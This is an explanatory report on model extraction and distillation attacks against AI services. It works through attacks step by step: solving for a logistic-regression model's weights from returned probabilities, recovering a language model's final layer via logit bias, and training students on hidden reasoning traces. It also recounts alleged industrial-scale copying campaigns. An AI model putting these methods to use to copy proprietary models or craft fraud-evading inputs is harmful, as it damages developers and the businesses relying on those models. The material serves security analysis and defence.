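# Model extraction and distillation as security threats to AI services

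## What is being copied, and what would count as a threat to the service?

Model extraction means using an AI model's answers to recover its inner workings or to build a second model that behaves like it. Many copiers use distillation, which means training their own model on the answers. Distillation is an ordinary engineering technique that developers regularly use on their own models. When somebody does it to another company's model without permission, AI companies call it a distillation attack, and governments also use the term "adversarial distillation". Anyone who can send the model questions and keep the replies can do this without breaking into the company's systems.

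In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in its quarterly report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), that model extraction and distillation attacks do not "typically represent a risk to average users". The group reasoned that these attacks do not threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI services. It placed the risk on model developers and service providers instead.

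In the first half of that statement, "typically" and "average" allow for unusual attacks and unusual users, but the reason that follows has no qualifier. That reason also concerns AI services, not AI models. The statement does not address members of the public who never use the service, although the analysts' own examples include an adversary who copies a coding model to run it "in an environment without guardrails".

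The same Google analysts still described the copying as intellectual property theft. They reported frequent attempts by private companies and researchers around the world, including one that used more than 100,000 prompts. Six days later, the group's chief analyst, Hultquist (2026), called the copying "a clear business risk to model developers and enterprises" in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* and expected it to spread beyond the leading laboratories as other firms open their models to customers. Google's summary for general readers, *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026), used the phrase "corporate espionage". Espionage breaches confidentiality, so Google's position is consistent only if the secrets taken are not the service's.

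US agencies have since treated distillation as a security matter. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…*. The Information reports in *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* that Chinese developers have been turning to Google's Gemini models since Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down on copying.

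### Models, teachers and students

A deployed AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, according to an introduction to AI security from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Engineers call these numbers parameters or weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs are good enough. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model.

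Most customers never receive that file. They reach the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The customer's software sends a query, and the company that runs the model (the provider) processes it on its own machines and sends back an answer. The provider is often also the company that trained the model (the developer), but a cloud company may run models that others trained.

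In distillation, a developer chooses a set of questions, collects a large model's answers to them, and trains a second, usually smaller model on the question-answer pairs. The first model is called the teacher and the second the student. After enough examples, the student answers new questions of the same kind much as the teacher would.

A company that distils its own model has an advantage over an outsider because it can see the teacher's internal workings. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next word or word fragment and then picking one. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might give "Canberra" a probability of 95% and "Sydney" 3%, but the user sees only "Canberra". The owner can train the student on all these probabilities, or on the teacher's internal activations. Unauthorised copiers often have only the finished text, according to *Adversarial Distillation*,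 a February 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models.

Developers distil their own models because a small student costs less to run and responds faster. It may also fit on a phone, or specialise in a field such as the life sciences. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of copying its Claude models, but it also calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that leading laboratories routinely make cheaper versions of their own models this way. Google sells distillation to its cloud customers, and some openly released models have licences that let anyone distil them. The three US agencies also acknowledge in their advisory that the technique is legitimate and useful.

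Distillation counts as an attack when it is done without the model owner's permission. Google's terms of service forbid distillation from Gemini without the company's consent, and Anthropic bases its complaint on breaches of its terms and regional restrictions. The sellers of models drew this line, and they have an obvious interest in where it runs. It is also hard to tell from the outside whether a request crosses it. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every copying method on its list also has harmless uses. A request for step-by-step reasoning about a chemistry problem may come from a student, a company comparing products, or a copier collecting training examples.

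### Copying by query and stealing the weights

The older way to take a model is to steal the file that holds its weights, either by breaking into the developer's network or by having an employee carry the file out. Google's analysts wrote that people who wanted a company's technology used to have to break into its systems and steal its trade secrets, whereas a customer can now try to clone some of a model's abilities through ordinary API access.

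Stolen weights, as CSET points out, give the thief an exact replica, which the thief can run at once or train further. Training on recorded answers produces only an approximation, though possibly a very capable one, and its quality depends partly on how many answers the copier collected and how much computing power is available for training. The commercial damage to the developer may be similar in both cases, since even an inexact replica can cause it to lose its investment or its lead over competitors.

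Whether copying a model counts as a security threat depends more on how the copy is made than on how good it is. Someone who steals the weights has to defeat a control, such as a password, a network boundary or an employee's duty of secrecy, and confidentiality has clearly failed. Someone who copies the model by querying it may not defeat any control, because the provider sends each answer to an account it has agreed to serve. Large campaigns often use fraudulent accounts, which obtain that agreement by deception, but a paying customer using its real name could collect the same answers.

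Google's February statement covers only copying by query, not weight theft or conventional attacks on the software around a model. The May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes one such conventional attack, in which a criminal group known as TeamPCP planted a credential stealer in popular software projects, including LiteLLM, a gateway through which many programs connect to AI models. The tracker warns that the incident could expose large numbers of the secret keys that customers use to reach AI services. An intruder with these keys could pose as a customer, which is a threat to the service on any definition, whereas it is harder to decide whether copying is one.

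### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The three properties in Google's statement are the standard headings under which security specialists sort harm. A common reference for them is NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2004 for use by federal agencies. Its definitions, all three of which come from US law, run as follows:

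- **Confidentiality** is "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure". It expressly includes the protection of personal privacy and of proprietary information. A loss of confidentiality is an unauthorised disclosure.
- **Integrity** is "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". It includes authenticity, meaning that information is what it purports to be.
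- **Availability** is "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information", in the wording that OpenSSF's *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from an open-source security foundation, takes from a later NIST publication. A loss of availability is a disruption of access to information or to a system, or of its use.

The international standard ISO/IEC 27000 has a similar test for confidentiality. Information must not be "made available or disclosed to unauthorized individuals, entities, or processes", as reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Confidentiality*.

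Each of these definitions requires a specific asset, some information or system that can suffer the loss, and so cannot be applied to "a service" in general. Each also requires an owner, or at least someone with the right to set the rules, because terms like "authorized" and "improper" mean nothing until someone has decided who may see or change what. The engineering association IEEE makes this explicit for confidentiality, which is violated when someone reads, copies or transmits data without the access rights set by its owner or custodian. Availability depends in the same way on who is entitled to use the system, and is lost when the system does not respond to them.

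NIST had little need to discuss ownership because it was writing for agencies, each of which looks after its own information and systems. Ross and Swanson describe the standard's purpose in terms of an agency's concern for the three properties and the possible impact on its assets and operations. In a commercial AI service, by contrast, one company owns the weights, another may run them, and the conversations they process contain confidential information from thousands of customers.

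The standard also distinguishes whether a property has been lost from how much harm the loss does, while Google's sentence combines the two. NIST grades the harm as low, moderate or high according to the effect on an organisation's operations, on its assets or on individuals. An unauthorised disclosure with limited effects is still a loss of confidentiality. So even if average users come to little harm, that does not show that confidentiality is intact.

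The mention of proprietary information creates a further difficulty for Google's wording, because a developer's trade secrets are plainly proprietary. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'*, by Jagielski and Papernot (2020), who helped to develop extraction attacks, says that in security jargon such an attack "targets the model's confidentiality". The paper refers to the model, whereas Google refers to the service. Both statements can be true if "service" means only what customers entrust to the provider and what they get back from it, but at least one is wrong if it includes the model.

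### A grid of assets and parties

We can identify threats by considering one asset and one party at a time. Five assets matter here: the model itself, its training data, an operator's private instructions, users' conversations (including any files they upload), and the running service, meaning the machines and software that return answers. An operator is a business that builds its own product on a provider's model, such as a shop with an AI assistant. It usually gives its instructions as hidden text before each customer's message, telling the model how to behave.

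The parties are the developer, the provider, the user and the public. An operator counts as a provider here, because its customers deal with it rather than with the company behind the model. The table shows what each party has at stake in each asset.

| Asset | Developer | Provider | User | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Research spending and trade secrets | Income from selling access | Correct answers | Safeguards against dangerous uses |
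| Training data | The cost of collecting and preparing it | Promises to customers who supplied data | Privacy, if their own data went into training | Privacy of the people who appear in it |
| Private instructions | Little | The operator's product design | An assistant that behaves as the operator intended | Little |
| Conversations | Reputation | Legal duties and customers' trust | Privacy and business secrets | Privacy of the people whom users mention |
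| Running service | Reputation | Income and computing capacity | Access when they need it | Other services that depend on it |

A claim that copying threatens the service is then a claim about a specific cell and a specific property. For example, copying may harm the developer by damaging the model's confidentiality without affecting the service's availability to users.

Suppose a bank has trained a model to spot fraudulent card payments and sells access to it. Online shops send the details of each payment through an API and receive a score from 0 to 100. A rival opens an account as a shop, submits 50,000 payments, records the scores, trains its own fraud model and sells it at half the price. Google's analysts gave a similar example of a competitor copying a model for financial analysis.

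The shops' scores arrive as quickly and are as accurate as before, and the rival has seen none of their payments. So "no threat" is true in the user's column for the conversations and the running service, but false, or at least very doubtful, in the developer's column for the model. The bank's judgement about which payments look suspicious was proprietary and took years of data to form, and a competitor now has a working approximation of it.

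Suppose instead that the copier is a fraud ring, which uses the same queries and training method but wants a model to practice on rather than scores to sell. It tries thousands of disguised payments on its copy, unobserved, until it finds some that score low, and then sends those to the shops. If the bank's model makes the same mistakes as the copy, it will give them low scores too. Jagielski and Papernot call these two motives theft and reconnaissance, and point out that they require different copies. The rival wants accuracy, and would welcome a copy that is right more often than the original, while the ring wants fidelity, meaning a copy that agrees with the original even where the original is wrong. Reconnaissance therefore also threatens the user's stake in correct answers, because the shops get bad scores.

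The two researchers suggest that a high-fidelity copy might also be used to attack the privacy of the original model's training data. For the bank, that data would be the payment histories of its cardholders, most of whom have never heard of the scoring service and would not count among its users.

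## How does someone copy a model through its query interface?

The bank's fraud model answers each payment with a score rather than a plain yes or no, which makes it much easier to copy. How much a copier can recover depends on the size of the model and how much information each answer contains. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) therefore describes a copier by the number of queries it can make, the number of different prompts available to it, and the details of the interface. A few dozen queries can be enough to recover every parameter of a small model that returns exact probabilities. If a large language model returns only text, a copier can't recover any of its parameters but can still train another model on the text.

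### Solving for the parameters

Some commercial models are short formulas. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no questions, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total into a probability. With two inputs, the whole model is:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The parameters are the two weights and the constant b, and the provider keeps all three secret. The second line turns any total z into a probability p between 0 and 1, and anyone can reverse it with z = ln(p / (1 − p)). Each returned probability therefore gives the copier one linear equation in the three parameters, and three such equations are enough to solve for them.

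Suppose the bank's model looks only at the amount of a payment (x₁, in hundreds of dollars) and at whether the delivery address is new (x₂ = 1) or known (x₂ = 0). The copier submits three payments and converts the probabilities:

| Payment | Probability returned | z | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100, known address | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w₁ + b = −1.5 |
| $200, known address | 0.2689 | −1.0 | 2w₁ + b = −1.0 |
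| $100, new address | 0.5000 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b = 0 |

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₁ = 0.5, and subtracting the first from the third gives w₂ = 1.5, so b must be −2. The copier can now score payments without the bank. For $400 and a new address, z is 2 + 1.5 − 2 = 1.5 and the probability of fraud is 0.82, the same answer the bank would have charged for.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that this method worked against the commercial services of the time. A logistic regression with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough if none of the resulting equations follows from the others. The researchers built test models from public data on subjects such as income, breast cancer and mushrooms. They needed 41 queries on average to copy a model, and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same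 answers as the originals on every input they tried. At Google's prices, a copy would have cost less than ten cents. The size of the training set doesn't affect this cost, because training on more data doesn't add weights to the model.

On Amazon's service, the team copied a model that recognises handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds. They attacked models in their own accounts, so no customer lost anything. Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of questions, do not produce equations of this kind. However, the services gave each answer a confidence value, which almost served as a label for the path the input had taken through the tree. By changing one input at a time and noting when the value changed, the team reconstructed two trees on another service, BigML, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and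 the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

Such an attack reveals most things about the model, but not how the bank chose the model's inputs or, in most cases, whose payments it was trained on. The copier has to know what type of model to solve for, and providers do not always disclose this. Tramèr and colleagues had to work out Amazon's by experiment. If the service returns only a yes or no, without the probability, copying can take up to 100 times as many queries, but the resulting copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs for several types of model.

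Larger neural networks are much harder to copy. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues recovered the weights of two-layer networks from their outputs alone. They also proved that no method can efficiently make exact copies of every such network this way. As a worst case, they constructed a network only 30 units wide that returns zero for all but about one in 10²⁴ possible images, so a copier can find an exception only by trying images until one works.

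### Recovering one layer of a language model

None of these exact methods works on a large language model. They typically change an input by a tiny amount and measure how much the output changes, but a prompt is made of whole words and word fragments, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. Language models are also far larger, and their interfaces return less precise numbers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) started from the output end instead and recovered the final layer of commercial OpenAI models. This was the first attack to extract precise information about the inside of a deployed large language model, but it no longer works because providers have since changed their interfaces.

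To choose the next token (a word or word fragment), a language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Its last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix, W, to produce one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A final step converts the logits into probabilities. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, W turns 4,096 hidden numbers into 32,000 logits, so the logits contain only 4,096 numbers' worth of information.

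A toy model with four tokens and two hidden numbers shows how this gives the hidden size away. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). The copier sees only the last column of this table:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| C | (2, −1) | 2, −1, 1, 5 |
| D | (5, 5) | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

The logits for C equal those for B minus those for A, and the logits for D equal those for B plus twice those for A. Every list the copier gets from a new prompt will also be a combination of the lists for A and B. The number of independent lists, called the rank, is therefore 2, which is also the hidden size.

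The copier can also recover most of the last layer from the same lists. Writing the logits for A and B side by side as two columns gives W multiplied by a small unknown matrix, G, whose columns are the two hidden vectors. The copier cannot fully determine G from outside, because a model with WG as its last layer would give the same answers as the original if its earlier layers compensated for G. So the copier knows the last layer only "up to a linear transformation", which in the toy model means that the four numbers in G are still unknown.

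In real models, computers round numbers, so no list is an exact mixture of others. The researchers therefore looked for the point after which additional lists contributed only rounding noise. They tested this method on six open models whose hidden size was public, and their estimate was off by at most one for five of them.

Commercial services did not return full lists of logits, but OpenAI's interface at the time returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also had a feature called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the logits of tokens they chose and which some use to constrain what a model writes. The team could reconstruct the full list by raising a few tokens at a time into the top five and then subtracting the adjustment. With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five models in service on 1 January 2024.

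| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish two of them. To keep the weights secure, the researchers chose not to extract the layer from the last three models, so the table gives estimates for it.

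The last layer of the LLaMA model has about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layer before it, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had. Someone who copies the last layer learns how wide the model is, but can't use that layer alone to answer questions.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. The researchers' suggested fixes included removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, and refusing requests that combine logit bias with probabilities. The last of these makes the attack about ten times as expensive. According to Libon and colleagues, many providers have since restricted the probabilities they return. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Caliber* that some commercial language models still return probabilities for the most likely tokens. Those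 probabilities alone do not make the attack possible again, since every version of it also needed logit bias.

### Training on the answers

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to copy the behaviour of an existing model, the teacher, without recovering the teacher's parameters. Training the student requires a loss, which measures how far its answers are from the teacher's. The copier chooses the loss based on whether the interface returns probabilities or only text.

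The classic method uses the model's output probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) pointed out in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that a model's small probabilities for wrong answers contain much of what it has learned. Given a picture of a BMW, a model may assign "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, a difference that the label "BMW" alone would not show.

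Such numbers are too small to influence training much, so Hinton and colleagues enlarge them with a setting called the temperature, T. If zᵢ is the logit for answer i, the softened probability of that answer is:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1 this is the model's ordinary probability. Suppose a teacher gives Canberra 95%, Sydney 3% and Melbourne 2% as the capital of Australia. At T = 2 these figures become 76%, 13% and 11%. Canberra is still clearly first, but the student now gets a usable signal about the other two. The soft-label loss compares the teacher's softened probabilities, pᵢ, with the student's, qᵢ, at the same temperature:

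L(soft) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Trainers who also know the correct answers can add an ordinary loss for those answers. They then multiply the first loss by T², because a higher temperature T would otherwise weaken its effect.

In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors, while a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made only 74. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they corrected a single parameter, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It could have learned about 3s only from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

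A rival who collects the bank's scores can use essentially this loss. Wang and colleagues give an equivalent formula for any service that returns scores. They note that a student needs far fewer examples with full scores than with labels alone.

Copiers of commercial language models usually have to manage without probabilities. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a newer distillation method, describes text-only access as the practical reality for models such as GPT-5 and Claude. The copier can then use the same loss that developers use for ordinary training on text. If the teacher answered a prompt x with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is:

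L(text) = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here q is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the teacher's answer so far. If the student assigns "Canberra" a probability of 20%, that token adds 1.6 to the loss, and at 90% it adds only 0.1. Training lowers the total loss by making the teacher's tokens more probable. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, calls this "hard" distillation and training on the teacher's probabilities "soft" distillation.

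Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, developed the text-only method to make translation models smaller. In their experiments with German and English, the single translation they kept for each sentence accounted for only about 1.3% of the probability the teacher assigned across all possible translations. Even so, students that learned from these texts translated English into German better than students that learned from word-by-word probabilities. For Thai and English, the two methods did about equally well. A service therefore cannot prevent distillation just by withholding its model's probabilities.

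### Why reasoning and grades are worth more than bare answers

A bare answer to a maths problem, such as "−1/3", gives the student only a few tokens to learn from and doesn't show how the teacher reached it. A reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that some models produce before the final answer, can run to thousands of tokens. Each token adds a term to the text loss, and the reasoning steps are small enough for a weaker model to learn.

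Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested how much detailed reasoning helps when copying GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model that shows customers only a summary of its reasoning. A small Llama model trained on the summaries and answers solved 16.4% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition-level questions. The same Llama model solved 52.4% when trained on full-length traces that another model had reconstructed. The Llama model never saw OpenAI's hidden traces, so detailed working seems to be valuable even when it is only a plausible reconstruction. Training on answers alone can make a model worse. A Qwen model's score on MATH500 fell from 71.2% to 61.0% after this kind of training. The researchers suspect that Qwen's makers had already optimised it for this test.

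Graded answers are also useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A simple program can grade a sum or a piece of code, but not medical advice or an essay. For open-ended tasks, developers commonly have a strong language model score each answer against a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude score answers against rubrics, so that Claude in effect served as the grader for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning.

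A student model might write four replies to a patient's question, which the teacher model then scores 3, 8, 5 and 2 out of 10. These scores give the student feedback on its own attempts, including mistakes that the teacher's answers would never illustrate because the teacher would not make them. The student also does not have to copy the teacher's wording. In principle, it can keep improving as long as the teacher can tell a better reply from a worse one, even if the teacher could not have written the better reply itself.

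### What counts as a good copy

Jagielski and colleagues define three goals for someone copying a model. The most demanding is functional equivalence, where the copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input. Fidelity is the share of inputs, within a range the copier cares about, on which the two models agree. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy is right, whatever the original's answer.

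A functionally equivalent copy may still have different weights from the original. In many networks, an engineer could double the weights going into a unit and halve those coming out without changing any answers, so queries can't reveal which version the provider is running.

A copy's fidelity and accuracy can differ when the original makes mistakes. Suppose the bank's model judges eight out of ten payments correctly. A copy that reproduces all ten verdicts has 100% fidelity and 80% accuracy. A copy that judges all ten correctly has 100% accuracy but only 80% fidelity, because it disagrees with the bank's model on the two payments that model gets wrong. The bank's rival would choose the accurate copy, and the fraud ring would choose the faithful one, or ideally a functionally equivalent one. The ring's copy must agree with the original on the unusual inputs the attack will use, and agreement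 on everyday payments may not ensure that.

The equation-solving attack on logistic regression produces a functionally equivalent copy, apart from rounding, but distillation does not. To explain why, Jagielski, Papernot and their colleagues ran a developer's own training procedure twice with the same data and settings, and got two different models. The models differed because training starts from random numbers and takes the data in random order, and graphics chips do not always do the arithmetic in exactly the same way. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copier had all the training data and settings, yet the best copy agreed with the original only 93.4% of the time. Real copiers usually have neither the data nor the settings. The mismatch seriously limits an attacker who needs to predict individual mistakes, but it hardly matters to a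 competitor.

### How well current attacks do against language models

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six distillation attacks under matched conditions. Each attack trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to copy one with 70 billion, through an interface that returned only text. Four-fifths of the shared pool of prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and the rest came from question sets on subjects such as maths and science.

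The researchers measured accuracy as the average score on six standard tests. They measured fidelity by comparing the two models' answers to 3,000 open-ended prompts, using an automatic similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for unrelated texts. They tested all six attacks with 1,000 queries, and four of them also with 100 and 10,000.

| Attack | What the copy learns from | Accuracy (%) at 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 queries | Fidelity at 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 queries |
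|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The original's text, as in Kim and Rush | 60.7 / 61.1 / 60.5 | 0.34 / 0.34 / 0.14 |
| SODA | Pairs of answers, one from the original and one from the copy | 60.9 / 61.1 / 61.4 | 0.34 / 0.34 / 0.16 |
| QEDKS | The original's text, including replies to follow-up questions | 59.9 / 59.1 / 57.7 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.35 |
| Model Leeching | Only the final answer, cut out of the text | 61.7 / 61.1 / 56.3 | 0.34 / 0.07 / −0.01 |
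| LoRD | Comparisons between the original's answers and the copy's attempts | – / 57.4 / – | – / 0.29 / – |
| GAD | A second network that learns to tell the copy's answers from the original's | – / 55.8 / – | – / 0.15 / – |

Increasing the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 barely improved accuracy. SODA gained the most, at about half a percentage point, and two of the attacks did clearly worse. Fidelity fell sharply in three cases out of four. The SeqKD copy's text also became more repetitive, with the share of repeated four-token sequences rising from 12% to 46%.

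The flat results don't establish that 100 queries are enough to copy a language model, because they include no benchmark score for the 70-billion-parameter original or for the smaller model before it was trained on the original's answers. The smaller model was already a finished assistant from the same developer and may have scored around 60% before that training, so the copies could have learned very little. Much of the training set-up was also the same at every budget, so the decline at 10,000 queries may be due to poor training rather than a limit on copying.

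The figures show the difference between the two goals more clearly. With 1,000 queries, Model Leeching was as accurate as the best attacks but had by far the lowest fidelity, probably because it discards everything except the final answer. A competitor might be content with such a copy, but it would be poor at predicting how the original responds.

More elaborate training did not reliably help either. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced GAD and reported that it consistently outperformed plain training on text and came close to the commercial teacher. In the benchmark, however, GAD had the lowest average accuracy of the six. It came first on a school maths test, with 86.1%, but scored only 35.1% on a broad knowledge test, where SeqKD scored 58.6%. Liu and colleagues warn that an attack may look stronger in one study simply because of that study's choice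 of models, data or budget.

The kind of answer seems to matter more than the number of queries, at least at this scale. Zhang and colleagues drew on a set of 10,000 problems, the same number as the benchmark's largest budget, and adding detailed reasoning raised their student's score from 16.4% to 52.4%. Neither experiment can show whether quantity starts to matter at the much higher volumes that actual copiers have reached. Anthropic counted more than 150,000 exchanges in the campaign it attributes to DeepSeek, at least 15 times the benchmark's largest budget.

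## What have real copying campaigns taken, and what did developers lose?

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges made up less than 1% of the copying that Anthropic reported in February 2026. By September, Anthropic was attributing 151 million exchanges to one Chinese firm, Alibaba. These counts come from Anthropic, which is also the accuser. They are good evidence that rivals collect answers on a very large scale, but weaker evidence of how much the answers improved the rivals' models or what the developers lost.

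### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reported

Google disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that targeted Gemini's reasoning traces, which users normally see only in summary. The copier told Gemini that its thinking content "must be strictly consistent with the main language of the user input". The questions covered many kinds of task, and Google Threat Intelligence Group inferred that the copier wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. The group said Google's systems recognised the attack in real time, "lowered the risk" and protected the internal traces. It did not name the copier. Even without those traces, the copier may have kept something useful, because *The Distillation Game* (2026) found that student models still gained a nontrivial amount of capability from commercial models' summaries.

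In the same month, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo warning that DeepSeek was targeting it and other leading American AI companies to replicate their models and use them in its own training, according to Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI had already made a more specific accusation when DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, claiming that DeepSeek had tricked OpenAI's API into revealing hidden reasoning traces, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects article by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

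Anthropic has published the most detail. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 10 June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, in a letter to the two senators who lead the US Senate Banking Committee. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* gives the figures from that letter. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave a much larger count for Alibaba, according to WDEZ, a US broadcaster.

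| Accused company | Anthropic's disclosure | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Part of about 24,000 |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba, May to July | September 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

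The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their counts can't simply be added. At its peak, the later campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day. If all of them came from the 3,500 accounts, the accounts averaged more than 800 requests each per day.

MiniMax focused on Claude's coding and use of software tools. Moonshot sought these too, along with data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. It also had Claude write "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek used these replies to train its own models to steer away from such topics.

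Moonshot and DeepSeek also allegedly passed their customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its responses, according to WDEZ. This would have given them real questions as well as answers, including some sensitive information customers had typed in.

One training example may span many exchanges. A coding agent may send dozens of requests while it fixes one fault, so 13 million exchanges may contain far fewer completed tasks. Some of the traffic may not have been distillation. Proxy resellers mix copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The NSA, CISA and FBI say MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. Anthropic's February post does not explain how the company separated such uses from the collection of training data.

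### How the accusers identified the copiers

Anthropic says it attributed each of the February campaigns "with high confidence". It compared internet addresses, the technical data attached to each request (metadata) and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers at the company. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

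This kind of evidence can connect an account to a company but can't show what the company did with the answers. The case against MiniMax is the strongest on that point, because Anthropic discovered the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. The timing of the requests matched MiniMax's public product plans. MiniMax also redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. An ordinary customer might also switch to a better model, but hardly on that scale and with such narrow, repetitive prompts.

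Anthropic did not publish the request logs, internet addresses or payment records, and the only prompt it printed approximates those it had seen. Publishing more might have helped copiers avoid detection, but outsiders can't check the attribution without that evidence. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, takes the threat seriously, but its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* describes the counts as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also had a policy interest in the story. It has long supported restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and it argues in the February post that the campaigns strengthen the case for doing so.

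Outsiders can look for traces of copying in the accused companies' models. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) tested whether models gave consistent answers about their own identity. Z.AI's GLM-4-Plus, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers, and Qwen-Max often referred to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while another Chinese model, Doubao-Pro-32k, gave almost no suspicious answers. However, base models, which haven't had the final training that turns them into assistants, looked more suspicious than finished ones. Base models learn largely from web pages, many of which contain text written by ChatGPT and Claude, so some of these traces could be accidental.

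In a later test of writing style, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026, *Frontier models need only one text*) had 34 models from 11 laboratories write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked leading models which laboratory had produced each text. The best models correctly identified the source of 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but at most 35% of those from the other eight. They usually mistook texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's, and texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's.

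Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason. The Kimi result fits the accusations against Moonshot. The Qwen result fits less well, since Anthropic's largest count concerns Alibaba and Claude, although the US agencies say that Alibaba copied GPT-5 too. Style is also a poor measure of capability, because a model can sound like Claude without being able to program like it, and a copier interested in code may pick up little of the original's prose style.

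### The dates in the US advisory

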